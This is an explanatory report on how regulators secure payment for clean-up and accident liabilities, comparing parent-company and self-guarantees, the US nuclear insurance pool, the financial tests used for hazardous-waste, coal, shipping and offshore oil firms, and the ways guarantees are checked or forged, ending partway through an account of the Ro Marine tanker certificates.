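In a parent-company guarantee, the parent promises to pay if its subsidiary does not. This counters the practice of putting a dangerous business in a subsidiary with few assets, because victims can also be paid from the parent's assets. Since the parent may have to pay, it has a reason to make the subsidiary safer, and it can do so because it controls the subsidiary. The guarantee costs little because no outsider takes on any risk.

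The main weakness of a parent company guarantee is that companies in a group often fail together. A parent in financial trouble may draw money out of a healthy subsidiary, and an accident at the subsidiary may ruin both. The terms can also limit what the guarantee covers. Until 2024, a company guaranteeing offshore clean-up had to cover all the obligations of everyone who held or operated the lease. The Department of the Interior now lets it guarantee only a fixed amount or particular obligations, so the government may again be unable to claim the parent's other assets.

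Former owners can serve as guarantors too. A company that sells an offshore lease remains liable for removing the wells and platforms that existed when it sold. In March 2026, the Department of the Interior proposed to stop requiring a guarantee from the current owner if a former owner liable for the work has a credit rating of at least BB−. Sellers have begun to protect themselves by making buyers provide bonds or pay into trusts. That may be effective, because a seller has its own money at stake and can tailor the terms to each buyer. But the seller is not liable for anything the buyer builds later, and it may no longer have a good credit rating when the platforms have to be removed.

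A self-guarantee adds no money. The firm passes a financial test and promises to pay from its own assets, which it would have had to do anyway. The only protection comes from excluding firms that fail the test. GAO examined federal rules for coal, metal mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that only the coal rules allowed self-guarantees. Three of the largest US coal companies had about $2bn in self-guarantees when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

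BLM ended self-guarantees for metal mines in 2001, reasoning that a firm sound enough to qualify should have little trouble obtaining another form of guarantee. The prices above support this, since a company rated A− or better could get the $50m bond for as little as $250,000 a year. Requiring a bond would be a fairly cheap precaution in case the company's finances decline.

### The nuclear industry's pool

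The largest US scheme of this kind combines ordinary insurance with a promise from every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at any other reactor. Congress created it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when the power industry was unwilling to build reactors without a limit on its liability. Insurers exclude nuclear accidents from all other US property and liability policies, so victims depend on this scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), these two layers of cover apply to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, which include all those now in commercial use.

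The first layer is $500m of liability insurance for each reactor site, the most that private insurers offer. The average premium for a site in 2025 was about $1.5m, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. An oil company rated B− would pay the same premium for a $50m bond. The insurer pays only after an accident, while the surety may have to pay whenever the company runs out of money.

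If damages exceed $500m, the operators in the pool share the excess, each paying the same amount per reactor. This payment, called a retrospective premium, is due only after an accident and is limited to $158.0m per reactor. With 95 reactors, the second layer is worth $15.0bn. A possible 5% surcharge raises the limit to $165.9m per reactor and the total for both layers to about $16.3bn.

If an accident caused $5bn of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500m. The other $4.5bn, divided among 95 reactors, comes to about $47m each. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7m a year, so payment would take two years. If a disaster used up the whole second layer, payment would take about seven years. The yearly limit protects operators from a sudden bill, but it could make victims wait.

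Operators must show every year that they could pay their deferred premiums. Under the NRC's federal regulation *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, they can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan facility or government securities held in escrow. They can instead submit a certified statement that they have enough cash, or could generate enough within three months. If an operator fails to pay, the NRC pays the operator's share and recovers the money from the operator, according to FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*.

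This arrangement gives operators a strong interest in one another's safety. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its 2025 accounts, Constellation Energy puts its share of the second layer at about $3.5bn, though it would pay at most $520m a year for any one accident. Trout describes how the industry supervises itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which NEIL requires its members to join. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. It once got a utility's senior executives dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the board and the NRC.

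The pool does less to make an operator careful about its own reactor. After the $5bn accident, the operator responsible would pay the same $47m per reactor as every other operator. The premium is also no higher for a more dangerous plant. Operators probably have a stronger reason to be careful because a serious accident could destroy their own valuable reactor. Companies whose accidents mostly harmed outsiders would lack that incentive.

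Above about $16.3bn, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides whether to provide more compensation. Critics see this limit as a subsidy, because it protects operators from the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8bn.

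Trout defends such a limit by arguing that a company's liability already stops at its assets. If a utility is worth $5bn, victims can recover far more from a $16.3bn scheme than from an unlimited right to sue. This argument fails when the owner is worth more than the limit, because victims then cannot claim the assets above it.

No accident has yet drawn on the second layer. Insurers paid about $71m of the $140m available in claims and legal costs for the most expensive accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The last lawsuit ended only in 2003, but insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated long before any court had ruled on liability. This is good evidence that the first layer can pay victims promptly after a moderate accident. Nobody knows how smoothly the NRC could collect billions from dozens of reactor owners, some of which might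 be in financial trouble.

Size limits also create a gap in this scheme. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the pool, and their operators need at most $74m of insurance. The federal government covers damages above the insurance up to a total of $560m, which is the limit on liability. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, as in a NuScale design, would therefore stay outside the pool despite generating 462 megawatts in total.

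### The forms compared

The percentages below are yearly costs as a share of the sum guaranteed, based on BOEM's 2018 prices and the average nuclear premium for 2025.

| Form | Who bears the loss if the firm fails | Cost to the firm | Who has reason to watch its safety | What can void or weaken the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | Surety, up to the penal sum, less collateral | 0.5% to 7%, plus the cost of collateral | Surety, but mainly its solvency | Cancellation, if the rules allow it; surety's insolvency |
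| Letter of credit | Bank, less collateral | About 1.75%, and less room to borrow | Bank, but mainly its solvency | Expiry; wrong documents; bank's insolvency |
| Funded trust | Victims or the public, for any shortfall | Lost earnings on the whole sum | The firm, if it can get unspent money back | Firm fails before the trust is full; bad investments |
| Liability insurance | Insurer, up to the policy limit | Varies with the risk; about 0.3% for nuclear sites | Insurer | Exclusions; false statements; lapse; insurer's insolvency |
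| Captive insurer | Reinsurers; victims, once the captive's money runs out | Capital, running costs and reinsurance | The firm and any reinsurers | Too little reinsurance; loans back to the owner |
| Parent-company guarantee | Parent | Very little | Parent | Parent fails too; narrow terms; cancellation |
| Self-guarantee | Victims or the public | Very little | Nobody new | Firm's own insolvency |
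| Nuclear pool | Site's insurer, then all operators, up to the limit | Insurance premium; after an accident anywhere, up to $165.9m per reactor | Insurer and all operators | Damages above the limit; too few solvent operators |

A regulator mainly concerned about unpaid clean-up bills can rely on bonds, letters of credit and trusts, provided the sum is large enough. Insurance and mutual pools are better if the aim is to prevent accidents. Whichever form it chooses, the regulator also has to confirm that the guarantee is genuine.

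### When the guarantor fails

Guarantors sometimes go bankrupt. A surety that had guaranteed $760,000 of restoration at four Alabama mines became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000, according to GAO. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond from another failed surety. These sums are small beside the $7.8bn of coal bonds then outstanding, and in earlier work on environmental clean-up, GAO rated the risk to the government as low to moderate for surety bonds and relatively high for self-guarantees. However, the state funds that protect policyholders of failed insurers usually exclude surety bonds, so the authority may have nobody else to collect from.

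A bigger danger arises when one surety guarantees many firms in the same declining industry. Suppose a surety with $100m of capital has issued $10m bonds to 50 mining companies, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. For simplicity, assume the surety pays every bond in full when a company fails and recovers nothing. It can survive ten failures. If the companies fail independently, the chance of 11 or more failures in a year is below one in 100 million. But if a collapse in coal prices ruins a quarter of them, the surety will owe more than its capital. Sureties that look safe in normal years may therefore fail when the public most needs them.

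The coal bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016 show how firms in one industry can fail together. They also shifted more of the risk to other guarantors. By late 2017, the three large companies had replaced their self-guarantees with other forms of guarantee, or were expected to. This was an improvement, since an outside company's capital now backed some of the promises. But the public was still exposed to a slump in coal if the new guarantor was a surety that depended heavily on the industry.

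Federal coal rules require a surety to be licensed in the state where the mine is, but a licensed surety can still depend heavily on coal for its business. The US Treasury limits the sureties it approves to 10% of their capital and surplus on any one risk, unless they share the excess with others. Each $10m bond in the example would just meet that limit, yet the surety would still fail in the slump. To prevent this, an authority would have to add up everything a surety had promised across the industry and compare the total with the surety's capital. It could then require the surety to pass part of the risk to reinsurers with little other exposure to that industry.

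## Testing whether a firm can vouch for itself

The financial test for a self-guarantee uses the firm's accounts or its credit rating. It is meant to exclude firms that are likely to fail or are too small to pay. A parent company that guarantees its subsidiary's obligations usually has to pass the same test.

### The hazardous-waste test

A firm that runs a US hazardous-waste site can pass in either of two ways, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR Part 264*. Under the first alternative, it must meet two of these three ratios:

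- total liabilities ÷ net worth: less than 2.0
- (net income + depreciation, depletion and amortisation) ÷ total liabilities: greater than 0.1
- current assets ÷ current liabilities: greater than 1.5

The first ratio is meant to detect too much debt. Net worth is total assets minus total liabilities, so a firm at the limit owes $2 for every $1 that belongs to its owners. The second compares a year's earnings with total liabilities. It adds back depreciation and similar charges because they spread the cost of past purchases over several years and use no cash now. A firm at the limit would need ten years of such earnings to pay off its liabilities. The third compares what the firm expects to turn into cash soon with the debts it must pay soon, and is meant to detect a shortage of cash.

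The firm must also be large compared with the estimated cost of closing its sites and looking after them. Its tangible net worth and its net working capital (current assets minus current liabilities) must each be at least six times that cost, and its tangible net worth must be at least $10m. Either 90% of the firm's assets must be in the United States, or its US assets must be at least six times that cost, so that American authorities can reach them.

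The second alternative replaces the three ratios and the working-capital requirement with a credit rating. The firm's most recent bond issue must be rated at least BBB by Standard and Poor's or at least Baa by Moody's. The other requirements stay the same.

Suppose a firm with $50m of obligations tries the first alternative. It has total assets of $1,000m, including $950m in the United States, and total liabilities of $600m, so its net worth is $400m. Its tangible net worth is $350m. Its current assets are $620m, its current liabilities are $310m, and its net income plus depreciation is $45m. It then writes off $120m of American factories and equipment that have lost their value.

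| Requirement ($m) | Before the write-off | After the write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities ÷ net worth below 2.0 | 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5: pass | 600 ÷ 280 = 2.14: fail |
| Net income plus depreciation ÷ liabilities above 0.1 | 45 ÷ 600 = 0.075: fail | 0.075 or lower: fail |
| Current assets ÷ current liabilities above 1.5 | 620 ÷ 310 = 2.0: pass | 2.0: pass |
| Net working capital of at least 300 | 310: pass | 310: pass |
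| Tangible net worth of at least 300 | 350: pass | 230: fail |
| US assets at least 90% of the total, or at least 300 | 950: pass | 830: pass |
| **Result** | **Passes** | **Fails** |

After the write-off, the firm meets only one ratio, and its tangible net worth is also too low. A write-off of slightly more than $50m would have been enough to make it fail the test. The firm's debts and cash are the same as before. The factories may have lost their value long before the accountants recorded the loss, and the firm would have kept passing until they did.

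### Coal mines, ships and oil spills

The federal coal regulator, the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), set its current test in OSMRE's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983). States need not allow self-guarantees, but those that do must apply at least this standard. A mining company needs five years of continuous operation and one of the following:

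- a rating of A or better on its most recent bond issue
- tangible net worth of at least $10m, liabilities no more than 2.5 times net worth, and current assets at least 1.2 times current liabilities
- at least $20m of fixed assets in the United States, and the same two ratios

A firm's self-guarantees for coal mining can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States, so that net worth must be at least four times the amount guaranteed. For hazardous waste, the ratio is six to one.

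Ship operators face a much simpler test, with no ratios and no multiple. *How to establish and maintain evidence of financial responsibility*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator that insures itself against oil spills to have working capital and net worth in the United States that are each at least equal to the required sum. An operator with several ships has to cover only the one with the largest required sum.

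The Code of Federal Regulations' *What financial test procedures must I use* sets a stricter limit for spills from offshore oil facilities. A company may rely on its own net worth for no more than the smaller of two amounts: a tenth of its owners' equity, or a tenth of its property, plant and equipment multiplied by the share of its assets that are in the United States.

The table shows how all four rules apply to the firm in the example, assuming that its $50m of assets abroad are its intangible assets and that its other long-term assets are all plant and equipment.

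| Rule | What limits the self-guarantee | Most the firm could guarantee before the write-off | After the write-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste, first alternative | A sixth of net working capital or of tangible net worth | $52m | Nothing |
| Coal mines | A quarter of US tangible net worth | $88m | $58m |
| Ships | US working capital or US net worth | $310m | $230m |
| Offshore oil spills | A tenth of equity or of US-weighted plant | $31m | $20m |

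The same accounts could support $31m of promises under one rule and $310m under another. Differences between the industries can't easily explain a tenfold gap, especially since two of the rules concern oil spills. The ship rule is the hardest to defend, because a shipowner whose net worth just equals the required sum would have nothing left after one bad spill, and any other loss in the same year would leave it unable to pay in full.

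### How well the ratios predict bankruptcy

EPA chose the hazardous-waste ratios by trying more than 300 combinations on the past accounts of 66 companies that had gone bankrupt and 178 that had not (*Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage*, 1991). A strict test makes healthy firms buy guarantees they don't need, while a lenient one leaves the public to pay when a firm that passed goes bankrupt. EPA picked the combination with the lowest total of these two costs. It expected 96% of healthy firms to pass, along with about half of the firms that would go bankrupt within three years.

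EPA expected the test to catch no more than about half of future bankruptcies. It later rechecked the test on companies that owned hazardous-waste sites, including 31 that had gone bankrupt and 608 that had not. Only about two-thirds of the healthy firms with more than $10m of net worth could pass, and the test was only slightly better at catching bankrupt firms than EPA had predicted. The sixfold requirements were largely responsible. EPA had added them as a precaution but left them out of its original calculations because it lacked data on what closing the sites would cost.

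In the study, the debt ratio and the earnings ratio each distinguished healthy firms from bankrupt ones fairly well. With either ratio alone, healthy firms could guarantee a share of obligations about 30 percentage points higher than bankrupt firms could. Liquidity ratios, such as current assets to current liabilities, worked so badly that bankrupt firms sometimes did better than healthy ones. Liquidity generally rose in the three years before bankruptcy. EPA suggested that failing firms were selling assets to raise cash, or persuading lenders to postpone short-term debts.

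This matters for the example firm, which passes only because of its high liquidity ratio. In 1991, EPA proposed to drop that ratio. A firm would instead have to show either that its liabilities were less than 1.5 times its net worth, or that its net income plus depreciation, minus $10m, was more than 10% of its liabilities. The example firm would narrowly fail, because its liabilities are exactly 1.5 times its net worth and its earnings on the second test are only 5.8% of its liabilities.

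EPA also wanted to replace the sixfold requirements with tangible net worth equal to the obligations plus $10m. It estimated that the new test would cut the cost to healthy firms from $21.8m to $12.1m and the cost to the public from $9.8m to $6.9m. These figures are rough because the sample had only 31 bankruptcies, but changing a rule rarely lowers costs for both sides.

The old ratios were nevertheless still in force in July 2026 for sites operating under interim rules, according to eCFR's *Financial Requirements*. But EPA used the newer ratios in a separate rule for sites with standardised permits, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial assurance for closure*.

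OSMRE's choice of ratios turned out worse. In 1983, before the later study, it adopted two of EPA's original three ratios, leaving out the earnings ratio. It also relaxed both limits, because coal companies had to meet both ratios, whereas waste firms could choose two of three, and because the new limits better matched the coal industry's averages. An industry's average is a poor guide to safety when its companies may all get into trouble together, as several large coal companies did in 2015 and 2016.

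### Credit ratings

EPA added the rating alternative mainly for electric utilities, many of which were financially strong but could not pass the first alternative because they had negative working capital. Unlike a fixed ratio, a rating can reflect such differences between industries.

The evidence in EPA's analysis favours ratings. None of the 66 bankrupt companies in its first sample had a bond with an investment-grade rating (BBB or better), although about half of such companies would have passed the ratio test. However, many of the 66 may never have issued a rated bond, in which case the result shows little about the accuracy of ratings. A rating test also excludes healthy firms that do not issue bonds. OSMRE acknowledged that most independent mine owners would have no rating.

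Ratings also have the advantage that agencies keep long records of how often companies in each class default. Companies rated B−, for instance, have defaulted at an average rate of 8.73% a year. A regulator can use these records to decide how much risk to accept, whereas nobody can say what chance of default goes with a current ratio of 1.5.

If another company has insured a bond, the bond's rating may reflect the insurer's finances rather than the issuer's. Pennsylvania therefore rejects ratings that depend on insurance, according to the Idaho Department of Lands' *Corporate Guarantees and Self-Insurance as Financial Assurance* (2020), a comparison of state and federal rules. EPA's rule for standardised permits avoids the problem by using the rating of the firm's senior unsecured debt.

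Even an accurate rating measures only how likely a company is to pay its lenders. A company with an excellent rating and $350m of tangible net worth could not pay $1bn in damages. The hazardous-waste and coal rules therefore combine ratings with a minimum net worth that rises with the company's obligations.

### What net worth leaves out

Tangible net worth measures how far the value of a firm's assets can fall before its creditors lose money. Before its write-off, the firm in the example had $950m of tangible assets and $600m of liabilities. If the $50m clean-up is added to those liabilities, the assets could sell for 32% less than their value in the accounts and still cover everything the firm owes. That margin is useful, but the protection it gives depends on several things the tests don't measure.

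#### Book values

Accounts generally value a factory at what it cost, less depreciation, rather than at what a buyer would pay. Specialised equipment may be worth very little when its owner is closing down, particularly if competitors are closing too. OSMRE recognised part of this problem when it excluded unimproved land and unmined coal from its $20m fixed-asset test, because land values vary so much and coal in the ground is hard to sell. But both can still count towards a mining company's tangible net worth.

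Annual accounts also cover a firm's past finances. OSMRE said in 2016 that the accounts it receives may not reflect a company's current position, according to *GAO Urging Congress to End Self-Insurance for Coal Mines*, EHS Daily Advisor's trade-press summary of a GAO report.

#### Commitments off the balance sheet

The hazardous-waste rules define liabilities as "probable future sacrifices" arising from past events, so the ratios may leave out a debt that is only possible. Suppose the firm has promised to repay $200m of a sister company's loans if the sister company can't. While the sister company looks healthy, the promise may add little or nothing to the firm's recorded liabilities. If the sister company fails, the firm's tangible net worth falls from $350m to $150m. The accounts also don't include liabilities for an accident that hasn't happened yet.

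A subsidiary that applies to guarantee itself may pass the test easily, and then lose its assets to a parent that needs them to pay its own debts. Federal coal rules do not require such a subsidiary to submit its parent's accounts, as EHS Daily Advisor notes.

#### Assets out of reach

A net worth calculation subtracts all debts equally, but secured lenders get paid first. Suppose $400m of the firm's $600m of liabilities are secured loans, and the firm fails before the write-off. If its tangible assets sell for half their book value, they raise $475m. The secured lenders take $400m, which leaves $75m for $250m of other claims, including the regulator's $50m claim for the clean-up. The regulator gets 30% of its claim, or $15m, even though the firm's tangible net worth was seven times the obligation when it last passed the test.

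Assets abroad may be even harder to reach, and Boyd notes that firms sometimes move them there to avoid liability. The US-asset requirements partly address this. Accounts for a whole corporate group can also be misleading, because they add together the assets of separate companies, most of which may owe the victims nothing. The ship rule addresses this by requiring an operator to submit its own accounts or, if it can submit only group accounts, to include an accountant's statement of how much belongs to the operator alone.

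#### Wealth that falls in the same event

The most serious omission, at least for accidents, is that the same event may create the liability and destroy the wealth meant to pay for it. An explosion can wreck a factory, stop production and drive away customers before any victim has gone to court. Hurricanes damage offshore platforms and make them much more expensive to remove.

EPA's original test for accident liability overlooked the possibility that a large claim could itself bankrupt a firm. The test required minimum amounts of assets and working capital, but no ratios. EPA reasoned that the public would lose money only if a firm both went bankrupt and owed damages, and that two unlikely events had a very low chance of happening together. This is correct if the events are unrelated. If a firm has a 1% yearly chance of bankruptcy and a separate 1% yearly chance of a large claim, both will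 happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if half of all large claims bankrupt the firm, both will happen about once in 200 years.

In 1991 EPA proposed that firms have $10m of tangible net worth in addition to the sum they were guaranteeing, because it recognized that a liability could itself cause bankruptcy. BOEM, the offshore leasing agency, uses a similar test for companies that appeal its orders. According to eCFR's *How will BOEM determine if I am financially solvent?*, it presumes a company is solvent if its net worth is more than $300m above the guarantee BOEM would otherwise require.

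A fixed margin helps only if it is larger than the firm's other losses from the accident. A firm with $60m of tangible net worth could guarantee $50m under EPA's proposal. If the accident also destroyed $30m of its equipment, the firm would be $20m short. Under the old sixfold requirement, the firm would have needed $300m, which is crude but much stronger protection. A better test, unlike any of the formulas above, would estimate what the firm would own after the accident and compare that with the damages.

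### The offshore waivers

The cost of dismantling oil and gas equipment in US waters is probably the largest sum for which regulators have relied on a financial test. When companies finish operations, they must plug their wells, remove their platforms, and remove or clean out their pipelines. This can cost tens of millions of dollars per lease in shallow water and hundreds of millions in deep water. The Department of the Interior required a bond for this work but could waive it for a company that passed a test of financial strength.

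*Offshore Oil and Gas Resources*, congressional testimony by Rusco (2017), gives GAO's totals as of October 2015. The expected cost of the work was $38.2bn. The department held or had required about $2.9bn in bonds and other guarantees, and had waived about $33.0bn in bonds, so 86% of the expected cost depended on companies' own finances.

The government might have had to pay that $33.0bn, but other companies took on nearly all the obligations in the offshore bankruptcies that followed. The rule that former owners stay liable provided most of this protection, rather than the test's success in picking companies that would survive.

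GAO recommended that the department complete its plans to revise the procedures. The department issued new ones in July 2016, but in 2017 it delayed them for a review. BOEM's 2024 rule replaced the old test with one that relies mainly on credit ratings. A company does not need an additional guarantee if it or a co-owner of the lease has an investment-grade rating. If a company has no rating, BOEM can estimate an equivalent one from its audited accounts. BOEM can also waive the guarantee for a lease whose proven oil and gas reserves are worth at least three times the cost of the work.

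The new test does not tie the exemption to a multiple of net worth, so a company keeps its full exemption as its obligations grow, unless the rating agencies downgrade it. The problem described above affects the reserves test especially directly, because a fall in the oil price reduces the value of the reserves and may also mean the wells need plugging sooner. In March 2026 the department proposed accepting former owners rated BB−, three steps below investment grade, which would have the government rely on weaker companies than the 2024 rule allows.

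### The case for self-guarantees

Self-guarantees are cheap. At BOEM's 2018 prices for companies rated BBB− or better, bonds for the $33.0bn of waived obligations would have cost $165m to $495m a year, excluding the cost of any collateral. Sureties probably would not have sold that much cover anyway, since it is more than four times the value of all the coal-mining bonds in 2017. A company that had to put cash into a trust instead would have less to invest in its business.

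If almost none of the companies that pass the test will go bankrupt, most of this expense is wasted. OSMRE made this argument when it adopted the coal rule, saying that some companies are sound enough that they are unlikely to go bankrupt. It also wanted a test that states could apply without hiring financial analysts. Excluding small firms loses little, because admitting them would bring only modest savings. EPA estimated that the required audits would use up more than half of the savings for firms with less than $10m of net worth.

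For accidents, another advantage of a self-guarantee is that it keeps the firm's own money at stake, which full insurance does not do when the insurer can't see the firm's precautions.

### The case against

Firms that can pass a good test can also buy a bond most cheaply, so a self-guarantee saves them little, while the public bears the loss if the test is wrong. A self-guarantee saves more for firms that sureties consider riskier, but the regulator has the most reason to doubt those firms' promises.

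Regulators also have a weak claim on the firm's assets if it fails. A 1979 coal rule required a mining company to back its self-guarantee with a mortgage or other security of at least equal value. OSMRE dropped this requirement in 1983, reasoning that a secured self-guarantee was just another kind of collateral. One critic replied that the financial criteria did not ensure that any assets would be free of other claims, and pointed to the Blue Coal Company, which had gone bankrupt although it would probably have met the criteria. OSMRE conceded that a regulator would probably be an unsecured creditor and might not be paid in full.

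Self-guarantees may make other guarantees more expensive. If the strongest firms stop buying bonds, sureties are left with weaker customers and have to charge more. Surety companies warned OSMRE that loosely run self-guarantee programmes might drive them out of the coal mining market.

Because of these objections, GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress consider ending self-guarantees for coal mines. The Department of the Interior neither agreed nor disagreed. Montana does not provide for company guarantees at its metal mines. In a 2004 report quoted by the Idaho Department of Lands, Montana called them risky because companies' fortunes can change rapidly. It had learned this from the 1998 bankruptcy of Pegasus, which owned the Zortman-Landusky mine. By 2018, almost $50m of public money had been committed to cleaning up the mine, though undersized bonds were also to blame.

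Other states have tried to keep some of the savings while limiting the risk. Pennsylvania requires a company's tangible net worth to be six times its self-guarantees for coal mining in the state, and refuses self-guarantees for costs that may never end, such as treating polluted water. Nevada lets a company self-guarantee no more than 75% of the cost of restoring a mine. For a $50m obligation, at least $12.5m must come from another form of guarantee, such as a bond, and a surety would examine the company's finances to protect itself before issuing one. But Nevada requires tangible net worth equal only to the cost of restoration, so a company with just $50m could self-guarantee $37.5m.

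## Checking the declaration and keeping it current

A financial test can exclude weak firms only if the figures are correct and recent. The firm supplies most of those figures and saves money by passing.

### The finance chief's letter

At a US hazardous-waste site, the firm's chief financial officer starts the process by signing a letter to the head of the EPA's regional office, or to the state agency that runs the programme there. The letter has fixed wording. The officer lists sites, enters their estimated clean-up costs and some figures from the firm's accounts, and works out whether the firm passes. In the version for sites with standardised permits, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wording of the instruments*, the officer divides one line by another and ticks yes or no beside each limit. An officer who cannot tick yes for either ratio must tell the authority that the firm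 will provide another form of guarantee.

The main hazardous-waste rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the firm to send two more documents with the letter. The first is an independent accountant's audit report on the firm's latest yearly accounts. The second is a report in which the accountant compares the letter with those accounts and states whether anything suggested that the letter's figures need adjusting. The firm must send updated versions of all three within 90 days after the end of each financial year.

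The comparison catches figures that the finance chief copied incorrectly or failed to update. In the earlier example, the firm's tangible net worth was $230m after the write-off, so the accountant would notice if its letter still gave $350m. But the comparison covers only figures that come from the accounts, and the clean-up estimates and the list of sites do not come from there. If the firm declares $50m of obligations but really has $80m, the accountant can still truthfully report that every figure compared matches.

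### What the auditor vouches for

An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole present the firm's finances fairly under accounting rules. Auditors check samples of transactions and look for errors large enough to mislead a reader, so smaller errors can remain. In a company with $1bn of assets, an auditor might tolerate errors of several million dollars, and the example firm passed the working-capital requirement by only $10m.

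The auditor does not promise that the firm will survive or that its factories would sell for their book value. US auditors must disclose any substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for about another year, but a landfill may need care for decades. The auditor does examine any provision for future clean-up in the accounts, but accounting rules generally discount costs that are many years away, so the provision can be much smaller than the sum a regulator would need if the firm failed now.

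Unfavorable audit opinions are still useful warnings. The EPA may reject a self-guarantee if the auditor expressed reservations about the accounts. An opinion that the accounts are misleading, or a refusal to give one, is grounds for rejection under the rule. The firm then has 30 days to provide another guarantee.

The authority has to check the rest itself by recalculating the ratios, questioning the clean-up estimates and comparing the list of sites with its own records.

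### One balance sheet behind many sites

The list of sites matters because a firm may use the same wealth to back promises in many places. The example firm could guarantee at most $52m under the hazardous-waste test. If it had $50m of obligations in each of two EPA regions, it should fail, because the total is $100m. But it would pass in both regions if it told each one only about the sites there.

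The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, identified this as a weakness in *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks* (2017). In an interview at one regional office, inspectors learned that a company could pass by reporting its obligations in a single region and fail once staff added the others. Staff did not have to check with other regions and rarely did. The EPA considered the firm responsible for listing every relevant site.

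But the rules did not always require a full list. Firms with standardised permits had to disclose all their self-guaranteed obligations, but few firms had them. The main hazardous-waste rules left out some obligations, such as those for petrol tanks and municipal landfills. Landfill operators kept their lists in their own files and did not have to send them to the EPA.

Neither the agency's Superfund database nor its hazardous-waste database could identify all the firms with several self-guarantees, so finding them would have taken a long manual search. In February 2017, Superfund staff estimated that 17 parties had each self-guaranteed work at more than one Superfund site. These parties accounted for 53 sites, not counting any obligations under other programmes. The hazardous-waste programme could not produce an estimate.

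The amount of money at risk is much less clear. An earlier alert, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Significant Data Quality Deficiencies Impede EPA's Ability to Ensure Companies Can Pay* (2016), warned that the EPA lacked accurate data on guarantees. The agency's records then showed $577m of expired self-guarantees and more than $6bn that were too small or missing, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *EPA Lacks Control Over Site Cleanup Programs*. By 2017 the inspectors put the total of expired, missing and too-small guarantees at almost $3bn.

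The EPA replied that these figures reflected bad records more than missing guarantees. When it reviewed its Superfund data, the apparent shortfall fell from $7.7bn to about $780m. Such errors arose partly because the database had no field for recording that the EPA had agreed to accept a smaller guarantee. The agency was probably right that the inspectors' totals overstated the danger, but it could not supply a correct total. Because its records often wrongly showed guarantees as missing, it may also have overlooked some that really were. In October 2015, one region knew of 12 sites without valid guarantees, with a combined shortfall of about $78.2m. Seven still lacked valid guarantees in December 2017.

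Of the 27 regional staff who answered a survey question about obstacles to checking, 19 rated a lack of training and expertise as a moderate or extreme barrier. The inspectors' main recommendation was to study the cost of requiring full disclosure or abolishing self-guarantees, and then do one of them. The EPA opposed this, pointing out that the same staff ranked the current regulations last among eight possible obstacles, but it agreed to write procedures for checking with other regions. Lovingood (2018), in *Revision of Recommendations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9*, told the agency that the inspectors had revised the five recommendations it disputed. Elkins (2018), in *Acceptance of Corrective Actions Plan*, accepted the agency's plan that May.

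Coal regulators had the same problem across state borders. A mining company's self-guarantees cannot exceed 25% of its US tangible net worth, but GAO was told that a state might not know about the company's self-guarantees elsewhere. A company with $1bn of tangible net worth could give $200m of self-guarantees in each of four states. Each state would see only 20%, although the total was 80%. The obvious remedy is a national register that groups self-guarantees by parent company.

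### Checking an outside guarantor

A guarantee from a bank, surety or insurer needs different checks, because the document or the guarantor may be fake. Suppose a firm submits a $50m surety bond. The authority should first confirm that the surety exists and is allowed to issue such bonds. For US sureties, it can use the Treasury's list of approved companies, Circular 570, which gives each company's contact details, the states that license it and the largest risk it may take on one bond. If the surety's limit is $30m, the authority needs evidence that other approved companies have taken on the remaining $20m.

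The authority should then ask the surety to confirm the bond's number, its amount, and the signing agent's power to sign it. The authority should take the surety's contact details from the Treasury's list or a licensing register, not from the bond itself, because a forger would probably print a false telephone number there.

The authority also has to keep the original safe. The hazardous-waste rules require a firm that sets up a trust to submit an originally signed duplicate of the agreement. The EPA's inspectors noted that the agency needs such papers to collect the money, but one region had no process for getting them to the person who should store them. In another region, someone found a guarantee worth millions of dollars in a stack of papers in a locked drawer.

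#### Individual sureties

US federal contracting shows why an authority should not rely on a guarantor's own description of its wealth. Builders on large federal projects must provide surety bonds, and the government accepts them from individuals as well as companies. An individual surety used to submit a sworn list of the assets behind the bond, and the official handling the contract had to judge whether the assets were real and sufficient. Some sureties listed assets that were worthless or that they did not own.

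Even a real asset may be pledged for more bonds than it can cover. If someone pledges the same $50m property for ten $50m bonds, ten officials, each checking one bond, may all find that the property exists and is worth enough. In November 2015 Congress required individual sureties to pledge securities backed by the US government and deposit them. Officials no longer have to value unusual assets, and nobody can deposit the same security twice. However, the surety must own the full sum in safe investments, much like a firm that funds a trust.

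#### The Ro Marine certificates

Asking the issuer to confirm a document is useless if the issuer is part of the fraud. One such issuer was Ro Marine, a small company registered in Norway that appeared to insure oil tankers against spills and other losses. Many of the tankers belonged to the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions. *Skyggeflåten* (Espeland, Topdahl and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, found that Ro Marine had no licence to sell or arrange insurance. It also confirmed, from at least one source besides the company's own website, that more than 100 ships had used Ro Marine's certificates.

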